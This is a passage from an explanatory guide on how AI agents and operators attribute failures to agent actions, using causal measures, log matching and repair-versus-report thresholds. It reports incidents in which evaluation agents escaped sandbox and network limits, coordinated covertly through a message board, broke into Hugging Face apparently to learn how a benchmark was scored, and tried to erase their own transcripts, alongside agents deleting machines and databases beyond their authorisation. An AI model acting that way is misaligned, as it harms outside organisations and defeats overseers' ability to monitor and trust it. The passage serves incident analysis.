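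Keyed marking assigned 82–87% of the pieces to the right agent in texts written by four to six agents. Language models that divided the same texts among the agents without keys got less than 33% right, compared with about 25% for random guessing among four agents. The marking had no measurable effect on the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

Nian and colleagues also removed the agents' names from logs in the Who&When benchmark. Three methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 35–54% of cases with the names and at most 4% without them. Recovering the names from the text raised this to 21.5–24.5%.

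The method works only if every agent marked its text while writing and the auditor has the keys. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and translating the text into Chinese and back lowered it by 5.3. Nian and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge the marks.

It would also be of little use for the limit change, because the command is much shorter than the 64-piece window and its syntax leaves the model almost no choice of words. Even in a long text, the marks identify only the writer, so they can't show who later acted on it.

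### When one edit overwrites another

Knowing who made a change doesn't always show what the change did. Suppose the operator keeps the connection limit in a settings file with many other values.

| Time | What happens | Limit in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 17:50 | An agent reads the file | 40 |
| 18:00 | An engineer raises the limit | 60 |
| 18:05 | The agent changes a timeout and writes back the whole file | 40 |

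The agent meant to change only the timeout, but it overwrote the engineer's correction with an old copy. At 02:07 the programs needed 45 connections, which the engineer's limit of 60 would have allowed. The failure therefore depended on the agent's edit, although someone searching the agent's stated intentions would find only the timeout change.

To recognize this, the agent needs to know which version of the file it read and exactly how the file differed just before and just after its write. It can prevent the problem by making the write conditional on the version. If the file has changed since the agent read it, the storage system rejects the write, and the agent reads the new version and tries again.

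### Changes that are harmless alone

Removing any one of the three changes in the original example would have saved the orders, so any two of them together were harmless. An engineer could have tested the lower limit, the new service version and the nightly job individually and in every pair without finding a failure. Each agent or person could truthfully report that their change had passed its tests.

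Hu and colleagues describe the same problem with skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions or tools for a task. Each skill passes a safety review, but an agent that combines them breaks a regulation. They propose checking, before deployment, every combination of skills that could be active together. When somebody adds a component, the operator would test how it changes each party's contribution to possible harms.

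That quickly becomes a lot of work. Twenty changes have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the example shows that testing pairs isn't always enough. An operator can reduce the number of tests by testing only combinations of changes that affect the same resource. In the example, those are the changes to either the database's limit or the number of connections that programs open.

After a failure, an agent should check which conditions its earlier test depended on and whether they still held, because passing the test doesn't prove that the change was harmless. The 14:02 change was safe with 25 connections and would have been safe with 40.

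### Work that another agent uses later

An agent can also affect a system through something it leaves behind. Suppose one agent writes a script that sets a database's limit to 40, and a week later another agent finds the script and runs it on a second database. A delegation token would name only the second agent, which ran the script. The first agent chose the value, but its action log contains only the file write and no command to the second database.

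To connect the two, the second harness can log a hash of the script it ran. If it matches the hash of the file the first agent wrote, nobody altered the script in between. If it doesn't match, an investigator has to check whether somebody changed the number or only a comment.

The first agent can then say that it wrote the script and another agent ran it. The new failure might have happened even without this script, since the second agent might have written an equivalent one itself. Tracing the failure to the script also matters for the repair, because if somebody corrects the second database but leaves the script in place, a third agent may run it again.

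### When a person acts on an agent's advice

Advice is like the script, except that a person decides what to do with it. If an agent recommends a limit of 40 and an engineer sets it, the engineer is the actor. The agent's effect depends on what the engineer would have done with different advice or no advice.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study a case in which the two are harder to separate. In a simulation, an AI system recommends treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override its recommendations. A different recommendation could therefore help by proposing a better treatment or by prompting the clinician to choose differently.

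To measure the second route, they compare three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everything follows from that.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, with the actual result.
3. The AI takes all its actual actions, but the clinician does what they would have done in the first version.

The difference between the third version and the second is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, and it can be large. The researchers looked at failed treatments in which a different recommendation would have given at least an 80% chance of success. Even in simulations where the clinician trusted the AI considerably, changing only the clinician's responses would have given more than a 75% chance of success in nearly 40% of these cases.

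An agent that only gives advice cannot change the database directly. To find out what its advice caused, it would have to ask whether the engineer had already planned to set the value to 40, or look for a draft of the change that predates the conversation. The engineer's memory is a declared record and may be wrong, but it is often the only evidence of what they would have done without the advice.

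### Dividing a failure into shares

When several actions caused one failure, people may still want to know how much each contributed. The answer depends on the measure.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's gain among its members. Applying it here means starting with none of the actions and adding them one at a time, in every possible sequence. In each sequence, the action that first makes the orders fail gets the credit. In the original example, all three actions are necessary, so the credit goes to the last one added. Each of E, D and J comes last in two of the six sequences, so each receives one third of the credit.

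If we add P, the second agent's limit of 40 at the proxy, the first agent's limit becomes redundant and there are 24 sequences. E gets the credit only if D and J come before it and P comes after it, which happens in two sequences, so its share is 2/24, or 1/12. P's share is the same. The remaining 20 sequences are split equally between D and J, so each has a share of 10/24, or 5/12.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility asks instead how close an action came to being decisive. It equals

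1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the failure depend on the action. The failure already depends on D, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. It would depend on E if the second agent had not set its limit, so for E k is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

The third measure, which Hu and colleagues use, is the rise in the probability of harm. When applied to single actions in this example, it can only be 0 or 1.

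| Measure, with both limits in place | E | P | D | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rise in probability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Shapley value suits cases where people must divide a fixed total. If the lost orders cost $12,000, it assigns $1,000 to each limit and $5,000 each to the deployment and the nightly job. The degree of responsibility is better for deciding whose changes to examine, because it keeps both limits on the list and doesn't shrink just because other actions were also necessary. The engineer can use the rise in probability to answer the immediate question of what undoing one action alone would achieve, which for E is nothing.

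None of these figures determines who should make the repair. An engineer still has to raise both limits, however small the first agent's share is.

The Shapley value also depends on what the investigator counts as an action. If the investigator counted the decision to use a single database as a fourth necessary action in the original example, every share would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, while each degree of responsibility would stay at 1.

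Grouping actions by who took them changes the shares again. The second agent set the proxy's limit and also ran the nightly job. If those two actions are counted together, only the deployment is also needed to make the orders fail. The second agent and the person who deployed the service then each get a share of 1/2, and the first agent's share drops from 1/12 to 0. An agent that reports a share should therefore say whether it divided the failure among actions, agents or companies.

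### When agents respond to one another

These calculations hold the other actions fixed, but agents often react to what they see. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines how these reactions can make definitions of causation give wrong answers. A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process is a mathematical model in which several agents make a series of decisions, each with only partial information.

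In one story, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee. An assassin poisons the coffee only because the antidote is already there, and the victim survives. Halpern's 2015 definition allows an investigator to hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote. The victim then dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it.

In the equivalent database case, an agent raises the connection limit from 40 to 100, and a second agent that was waiting for the higher limit opens 60 connections. The order service uses 35, so all 95 fit. If we hold the 60 connections fixed, the higher limit looks like the cause of the successful orders, because 95 connections would exceed a limit of 40. But if the limit had stayed at 40, the second agent would not have opened its connections, and the orders would have succeeded anyway.

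Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it decided. They also extend Chockler and Halpern's method so that an agent can't lower its degree of responsibility by taking more of the actions that would have to be different for the outcome to change. Without this rule, an agent that set both limits itself could appear less responsible for each than an agent that set only one.

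They compared the definitions in simulated rounds of a card game. Each round had 12 actions, but most rounds had at least 13 actual causes, because a cause can be a set of actions. Correcting for the problems they identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method. Finding all these causes takes a lot of computation, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) developed a faster search in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*.

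*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step method for separating the effect that passes through other agents' reactions from the effect on the system itself. Suppose that, in the original limit change, the second agent adjusts its job to the limit and would have opened 30 connections if the limit had stayed at 100.

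| Limit | Connections the second agent opens | Connections wanted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (what happened) | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| 40, but the second agent acts as if it were 100 | 30 | 65 | 25 |
| 100 | 30 | 65 | 0 |

Leaving the limit at 100 would have prevented a net five refusals. The second agent's reaction by itself would have added 20, and the higher limit would then have removed 25. The net figure doesn't show either of these larger effects. An engineer who raises the limit without knowing about the reaction may be surprised by how many connections the database then has to handle.

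In one simulated sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. They attribute 45.6% of that effect to the later responses of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. They then use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI.

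### Why such shares are hard to verify

All these results come from simulations, where researchers can rerun events with a different action. In a real system, the records may be consistent with several explanations of what caused an event.

As with the flaky test, failure rates alone don't show which runs depended on the change. If a job fails half the time with either limit, the limit may make no difference, or switching it may reverse the outcome of every run.

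In their work on agent-specific effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming noise monotonicity, which roughly means that chance shifts the outcome in the same direction whichever action the agent takes. In the example, a run that is unlucky with one limit is equally unlucky with the other, so the limit makes no difference. The assumption produces a single answer, but the investigator has to rank the possible actions and outcomes. When the researchers deliberately used a wrong ranking, their estimates could be far off.

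Hu and colleagues' scheme for assigning responsibility has the same difficulty, because it makes a party's responsibility proportional to the rise in probability. A party that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm has no responsibility. Institutions such as regulators bear whatever the individual parties don't. The shares add up to 1, but the proportional rule fixes only the ratios between the individual parties' shares, so somebody still has to decide how much the institutions bear.

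The scheme also has trouble with duplicate causes, as the but-for test does. If two companies each set one of the two limits, both receive a share of zero.

To represent different kinds of responsibility, Hu and colleagues use a tensor, which here is a table with three dimensions: the party, the harm and the kind of responsibility, such as legal or professional. A party's overall share is a weighted sum:

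ρ(p, ω) = Σₖ wₖ · R[p, ω, dₖ]

R is the share of party p in harm ω for one kind of responsibility dₖ, and wₖ is the weight of that kind. If a company bears 0.5 of the legal responsibility and 0.25 of the professional responsibility, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, its overall share is 0.4. People must choose the weights for each use. Hu and colleagues expect disagreement about the weights and argue that writing them down at least makes the disagreement explicit.

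Hu and colleagues didn't test these shares in their experiments. They trained monitors to read the first part of an agent's run and predict whether it would fail. On four benchmarks, all the trained monitors did better than chance. In web tasks, one warning sign was the agent leaving the site to use an outside search engine. The estimated failure risk when this happened was 0.43. Hu and colleagues hold the platform operator responsible for this because it didn't restrict where the agent could go.

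An event that predicts failure may not cause it. For example, an agent may use a search engine because the task is already going badly, in which case blocking the search would not prevent the failure. To estimate the effect of the operator's restriction on search, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without it and compare failure rates.

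## Matching a report from outside to the agent's own records

Customers noticed the failed orders at 02:07 before any agent did. People affected by an action often see its effects first but usually can't tell who was responsible. When they report a problem, the agent or the people who run it have to check whether the report matches anything in their own records.

### Turning a report into a search

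Suppose a shipping company writes to the operator at noon that day. At 14:06 the previous afternoon, four minutes after the limit change, somebody replaced a price list on the shipping company's server. The report names the upload account and includes a hash of the new file. The operator can check whether one of its agents did this in five steps:

1. Copy every exact identifier from the report, such as account names, hostnames, network addresses, file hashes and times.
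2. Ask for any that are missing, including the time zone.
3. Search the records of every run and sub-agent, as well as the network logs and any outside storage the agents used.
4. Search several hours on either side of 14:06, because the two companies' clocks may disagree.
5. For each match, estimate how likely it would be if somebody else had replaced the file.

An operator can use a description such as "an automated program made many fast requests" to decide where to look, but needs an exact string to search the logs.

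Credentials need extra care, because a company that emails a stolen key gives it to everyone who can read the email. The two companies can compare hashes of the key instead. This is safe for long random keys, but an outsider could recover a short password by hashing likely guesses.

### How much a match is worth

A match counts for more if it would rarely occur by chance. The operator can express this as a ratio for each identifier:

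L = P(match | the agent did it) / P(match | somebody else did it)

If the matches are independent, multiplying the odds that the agent did it by each ratio in turn gives the new odds.

Suppose about 1,000 programs can upload files to the shipping company, so the odds that the report is about the first agent start at roughly 1 to 1,000. The operator's log shows that the first agent uploaded a file at 14:06, using the account named in the report.

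| Identifier | Chance of a match if somebody else did it | Ratio | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 in 2, because the operator's agents upload files all day | 2 | 1 to 500 |
| Account | 1 in 20, because the server has 20 accounts | 20 | 1 to 25 |
| File hash | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 400 to 1 |

The time and the account together leave the probability at about 4%. The hash raises it above 99%, because hardly anyone else would have uploaded exactly the same file. If the file had been a software library that thousands of companies use, the hash would have added very little.

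Matches are often not independent. If an intruder finds two credentials in the same leaked file, anyone else who has that file has both, so the second match adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### How OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face

Matching can be very hard when the outside report contains no identifiers, as it was after the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

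Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Hugging Face suspected a tool built for security research but did not know which language model it used. The disclosure gave no hostnames, account names or file hashes that another company could have looked up in its own logs.

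According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave three weeks before the report came out.

The evidence was already on OpenAI's servers, where the agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted to supply them with software packages. METR estimates that by the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files on this improvised message board concerned the attack. Searching it for "Hugging Face" would probably have revealed the connection, but OpenAI first needed a reason to suspect its own agents.

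At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that afternoon. The alert gave no indication of the break-in at Hugging Face. The activity that triggered it had played no part in that break-in, because by then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

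The connection was a storage account that the agents had used for both attacks. The account was at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

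Each match could have an innocent explanation:

| Match | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | A customer normally holds some Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face had found that an attacker took these two |
| OpenAI's hostname | A customer's machines may appear in Hugging Face's logs | The hostname came up in the investigation of the intrusion |
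| Storage account | Its password was public, so other intruders could have used it | Both companies found it while investigating, and OpenAI's agents had stored files there |

According to OpenAI's report, the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident, and the hostname and the account supported this further. The caution about the credentials seems right, because the agents had also found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other people could have found them too. The matches are much stronger evidence together, because OpenAI held things taken from Hugging Face and Hugging Face held traces that led to OpenAI.

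The matches gave investigators a reason to examine the agents' transcripts, which record the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models had driven the intrusion.

Hugging Face's records later showed that part of that statement was wrong. OpenAI had written that the models took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. According to *Hugging Face Breach*, an article by the security company SOC Prime, Hugging Face reconstructed the events and found that network restrictions had blocked the agents from its main production database. They had reached a different internal database, which held five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

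The agents' motive was easier to see from OpenAI's side. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, adds that they seemed mainly to want information about how the benchmark's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. An agent asking what it did to another company therefore needs that company's records as well as its own.

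### Signals from May to July

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

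On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user and signs that somebody had gained administrator access. They shut down the affected system, revoked credentials and built a new system. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

People at OpenAI had therefore seen the message board at least twice before the outage. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board or how significant the messages between agents were.

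One reason nobody connected these signals may be that each seemed to have its own explanation. In a test of hacking skills, a network scan can look like part of the test. After an outage, the obvious job is to restore the service and close the hole. Responders did both, but the repair did not change the agents' habit of looking for ways to communicate.

The records also made it hard to link one event to another. Many of the agents used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential could not show which run had made a request. Rebuilding Artifactory cleared the message board from the live system, although OpenAI preserved the old storage. The new board encoded messages in directory names instead of in files, so a search for the old kind of message could have missed them.

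OpenAI says this kind of behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. It plans clearer rules for escalating such cases and deciding which teams must take part.

A shared register of alerts would also help if each entry listed the run, the model, the machines and every outside service involved. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI could have searched the register for Hugging Face's name. On May 26, agents in unrelated research had used credentials they found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but an entry about it would have been a good reason to check what other agents had been doing there.

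OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI had also used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor for its retrospective reviews. If the current system benefited from the same work, its performance on this incident may be weak evidence of how quickly it would catch a different one.

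### Nine days from action to attribution

OpenAI recognized some of its agents' actions much sooner than others. For the last two rows, the table uses the publication date, so OpenAI may have known earlier.

| What the agents did | When | Recognized or published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the first request on the message board | May 12 | Late May, by an internal team | About two weeks |
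| Gained administrator access to Artifactory | June 26 | July 5, after the outage | 9 days |
| Took the first data from Hugging Face's production systems | July 11 | July 20, through the matching credentials | 9 days |
| Used accounts on four other outside services | From July 9 | Published July 28 | Up to 19 days |
| Created a repository on Hugging Face with exposed credentials | May 26 | Published August 26 | Up to 92 days |

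Attributing the Hugging Face intrusion took nine days. Hugging Face published its disclosure after five days, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. Once OpenAI had an internal alert to investigate, it made the connection by the following day. Better tools for comparing identifiers would have saved little time, because most of the nine days passed before anyone thought to compare them.

Asking the agents on July 16 would not have been a reliable shortcut. METR found that many of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators it identified, had ended by the morning of July 12. A new session would have had only the old records to work from.

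An agent that was still running might also have known only its own part. For example, one agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where other agents took them. To find everyone who contributed, an investigator has to trace the credentials from the agent that posted them to the agents that used them.

### Reconstructing events from incomplete records

Once a match has identified the right company, investigators still have to work out which of its agents did what. METR's investigation shows that this can remain uncertain even with good access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

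The researchers' collection of messages may be incomplete because it came from a single area of Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that this area held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through Artifactory, but the agents also shared files through outside services. OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages by then, but can't rule it out.

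Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the system sometimes reset an agent's container, which erased the latest part of its record. To measure the gaps, METR drew a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that those transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity.

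OpenAI had selected most of these transcripts by searching for the name of the main board's storage area. That search would miss any agents that acted against Hugging Face without using the board, and there could have been some among the tens of thousands in these evaluations.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. METR estimated those times and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time. Such estimates are precise enough to show that activity peaked on July 11, but they may not show which of two agents acted first if both sent similar requests within the same minute.

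The agents chose their own names for the message board, and some were ambiguous. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project and learned only on its third visit that the name referred to an agent. Two agents with the same task had names beginning with "PHASEONE", so a search for it would return both agents' actions.

The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only part of it. The analysis was unreliable in places. In one case, an agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and in another, an agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

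GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of the attacking agents had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

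Hugging Face also used AI to analyze its log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused because the log contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

A language model can save a lot of time in such an investigation if it cites exact log entries. If it cites a line that contains a credential, an investigator can look up the line and confirm the match. A summary's claim that an agent "probably took no further part" in an attack is much harder to check, because the evidence against it could be anywhere in the log.

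### What "no evidence" can mean

Companies often end an incident report by saying that they found no evidence of further effects. How reassuring this is depends on whether their search would have found such evidence. Let p be the probability of a further effect before the search, and s the probability that the search would find a trace of it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, and never mistakes something else for a trace, the probability of a further effect becomes

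p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

With a starting probability of 30%, the result varies widely:

| Chance that the search would find a real effect | Chance of an effect after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

In the last row, nobody has looked or the logs don't record that kind of event. A company could still truthfully say it has found no evidence.

Dubach likewise points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that some data may have left even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no bulk copying.

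In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. This was an interim result, because the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It also said that it had verified its published software packages as clean. That is a stronger claim than the one about models and datasets, because a company can compare a package with a trusted copy even if the log of the attack is incomplete.

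On July 28, OpenAI said of the four outside accounts that it had "not seen evidence of broader impact" on the services' providers. OpenAI can tell from its records what its agents sent and received, but not everything that happened on the providers' systems. Modal, a cloud company that hosted one of the applications the agents took over, later said that its platform had not been compromised. Modal's statement is better evidence on that point because Modal can inspect its own platform, although it also has an interest in the answer.

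Investigators can estimate how likely a search is to find an event by testing the search on events they know took place. METR did this with a sample of 100 messages. Even if METR had traced all 100, it could only have concluded with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the messages were untraceable. That would be about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages on the board.

A random sample also provides little evidence about events that destroy their own records. Some agents tried to trigger container resets so that recent actions would disappear from their transcripts. A successful reset could also have erased the evidence that it succeeded. METR considers a successful reset unlikely because the agents had a long history of failed attempts, but a transcript with no sign of one is weak evidence that none occurred.

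A useful negative answer therefore says what the search covered and where it had gaps. If the operator finds nothing that matches the shipping company's report, it could reply:

> We searched the action logs of all our agents from 12:00 to 16:00 UTC. They contain no upload to your server and no file with the hash you sent. These logs do not cover programs that an agent left running in the background, and we did not keep a network log for that period.

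The shipping company can then look for the missing information itself, for example by checking whether its server recorded the network address that the 14:06 upload came from.

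## How sure an agent should be before it acts on an attribution

An agent often has to decide what to do while it is unsure whether it caused a problem, and it can err either by leaving its own damage in place or by undoing someone else's change. Suppose the 09:00 session finds the connection limit at 40 and thinks an earlier session probably set it. If that is right and the agent does nothing, more orders will fail the next night. But an engineer may have chosen 40 because the server was short of memory, which each open connection uses. Raising the limit to 100 could then crash the whole database.

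### How often agents make these errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test that covers both errors. After a long coding session, an agent has to revert its own changes without touching the simulated user's work.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

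If these scores are shares of test cases, GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work but failed to revert its own changes perfectly in at least 35% of cases. For GPT-5.5, that figure was about 5%, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so failure rates in everyday use are probably lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident inside the company. A user authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped when the user objected.

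In April 2026, an agent running on Claude deleted the production database of PocketOS, along with its backups. PocketOS's customers use its software for reservations. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent had not checked whether the storage volume it deleted was also used outside its working environment. The company did not realize that the access token, which came from routine work, also gave access to production. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists lost reservations and customer records among the harms.

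Neither account shows that the agent believed it had created what it deleted. Both agents acted on a guess about which resource they were dealing with, and a quick check could have corrected that guess.

Better attribution would not prevent every destructive action, because an agent can correctly judge that a database isn't its own and still delete it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports internal signs that the model recognizes some destructive actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

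Newer models may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it doesn't separate attribution errors from other causes of destructive actions.

### When undoing a change pays

Let p be the probability that the agent caused the problem, which it can estimate with the counterfactual tests described earlier. Let B be the benefit of undoing the change if the agent did cause the problem, and C the cost of undoing it if the agent did not. Compared with doing nothing, undoing the change has an expected gain of

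pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 100, in any unit that suits the case.

| Action | C | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a limit that its owner can easily lower again | 20 | 0.17 |
| Raise a limit that may be protecting the server | 400 | 0.80 |
| Report the suspicion to an engineer | 1 | 0.01 |

The command to raise the limit is the same in the first two rows, but the threshold is almost five times as high if raising it could crash the server. Reporting requires far less evidence, because a mistaken report takes up only a few minutes of an engineer's time. An agent that thinks there is a 5% chance it caused the failure should report this but not raise the limit.

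The last row assumes that a correct report brings the full benefit of 100, but some orders may fail before an engineer reads the report. If this lowers the benefit to 80, the threshold for reporting rises only slightly, to 1/81, or about 0.012.

The option of reporting also raises the threshold for repair. With C at 20, repairing at once beats doing nothing when p is above 0.17, but it beats reporting only when

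100p − 20(1 − p) > 80p − (1 − p)

which requires p to exceed 19/39, or about 0.49. If C is 400, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95. So an agent that can reach an engineer should be considerably more certain before it makes the repair itself.

More evidence can also be very valuable. Suppose p is 0.5 and C is 400, and nobody is available to read a report. The expected gain from raising the limit is −150, so the agent should leave it alone. If the agent could look up for certain who set the limit, it would raise the limit only if it had set it itself, for an expected gain of 50. The lookup is worthwhile if it reduces that gain by less than 50.

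An agent can also lower C by making the repair easy to reverse. It can rename a folder instead of deleting it, or save the current settings before restoring the old ones. If the folder turns out to be somebody else's, they can change its name back.

The formula uses a single benefit, which can be zero even if p is high. In the earlier case of two limits, for example, raising only one saves no orders. Undoing the change can also do harm, even though the agent made it, if somebody has come to rely on the lower limit since 14:02.

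### When the agent misjudges the probability

The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that when an agent gives a probability of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. Agents may not be this well calibrated, since the models that Khullar and colleagues tested tended to overrate their own incorrect code.

The incidents in which Claude models attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests are a stronger warning. Anthropic says in its assessment that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

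Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a follow-up test in which researchers showed separate instances of the same model individual pieces of evidence from the incident. The instances correctly identified 79% of them as signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident identified 1%. The model was judging whether its surroundings were real rather than whether it had caused an event, but a model busy with a task could plausibly overlook evidence about its own effects in the same way. This is another reason to have a fresh session estimate p.

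Poor calibration matters much more for repairs than for reports. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 but is right in only 60% of such cases. If C is 400, it will go ahead with the repair, with an expected loss of 100. Reporting would still be worthwhile, because 0.6 is far above the reporting threshold of 0.01. An operator who doesn't trust an agent's estimates can therefore let it report freely and require a person to approve high-stakes repairs.

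### When reports are mostly false

With the low threshold for reports, engineers may start skipping reports, including true ones. If an agent reports every problem that it has a 2% chance of having caused, 49 out of 50 reports will be false.

The harm from a false report then includes the later reports that the engineer ignores. If a report takes 1 unit of the engineer's time and the loss of attention adds another 9, C is 10 and the threshold rises to 0.09. The right figure depends on how many reports the engineer already receives, which a single agent may not know.

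Asking the user questions has a similar drawback. OpenAI says in its developer guide to GPT-6 Astra that the model is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's researchers tested how well a monitor could detect needless requests for confirmation, which they treat as a way of avoiding the task.

The operator can reduce this problem by matching the kind of report to the strength of the evidence. A line in a searchable register interrupts nobody, so an agent can write one even when p is 0.02. A message to the engineer on duty needs a higher probability, and a phone call at 02:07 needs a still higher one, unless the possible damage is very large. Each report should give the probability and the evidence, so the engineer can decide which reports to read first.

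### Marking ownership at creation

An agent can avoid much of this uncertainty by marking each resource when it creates it, because it knows then that the resource is its own. An agent that finds an unmarked virtual machine three months later may have to search old logs.

- **Labels** with the run identifier, described earlier, also make cleanup safer. Before deleting a machine, the agent checks that the label names its own run or a run whose work it has inherited.
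- **Owner references** link one object to another that it belongs to. In Kubernetes, the reference includes the owner's unique identifier, so a new object that reuses an old name does not become the owner by mistake. When somebody deletes the owner, Kubernetes can delete the objects that depend on it.
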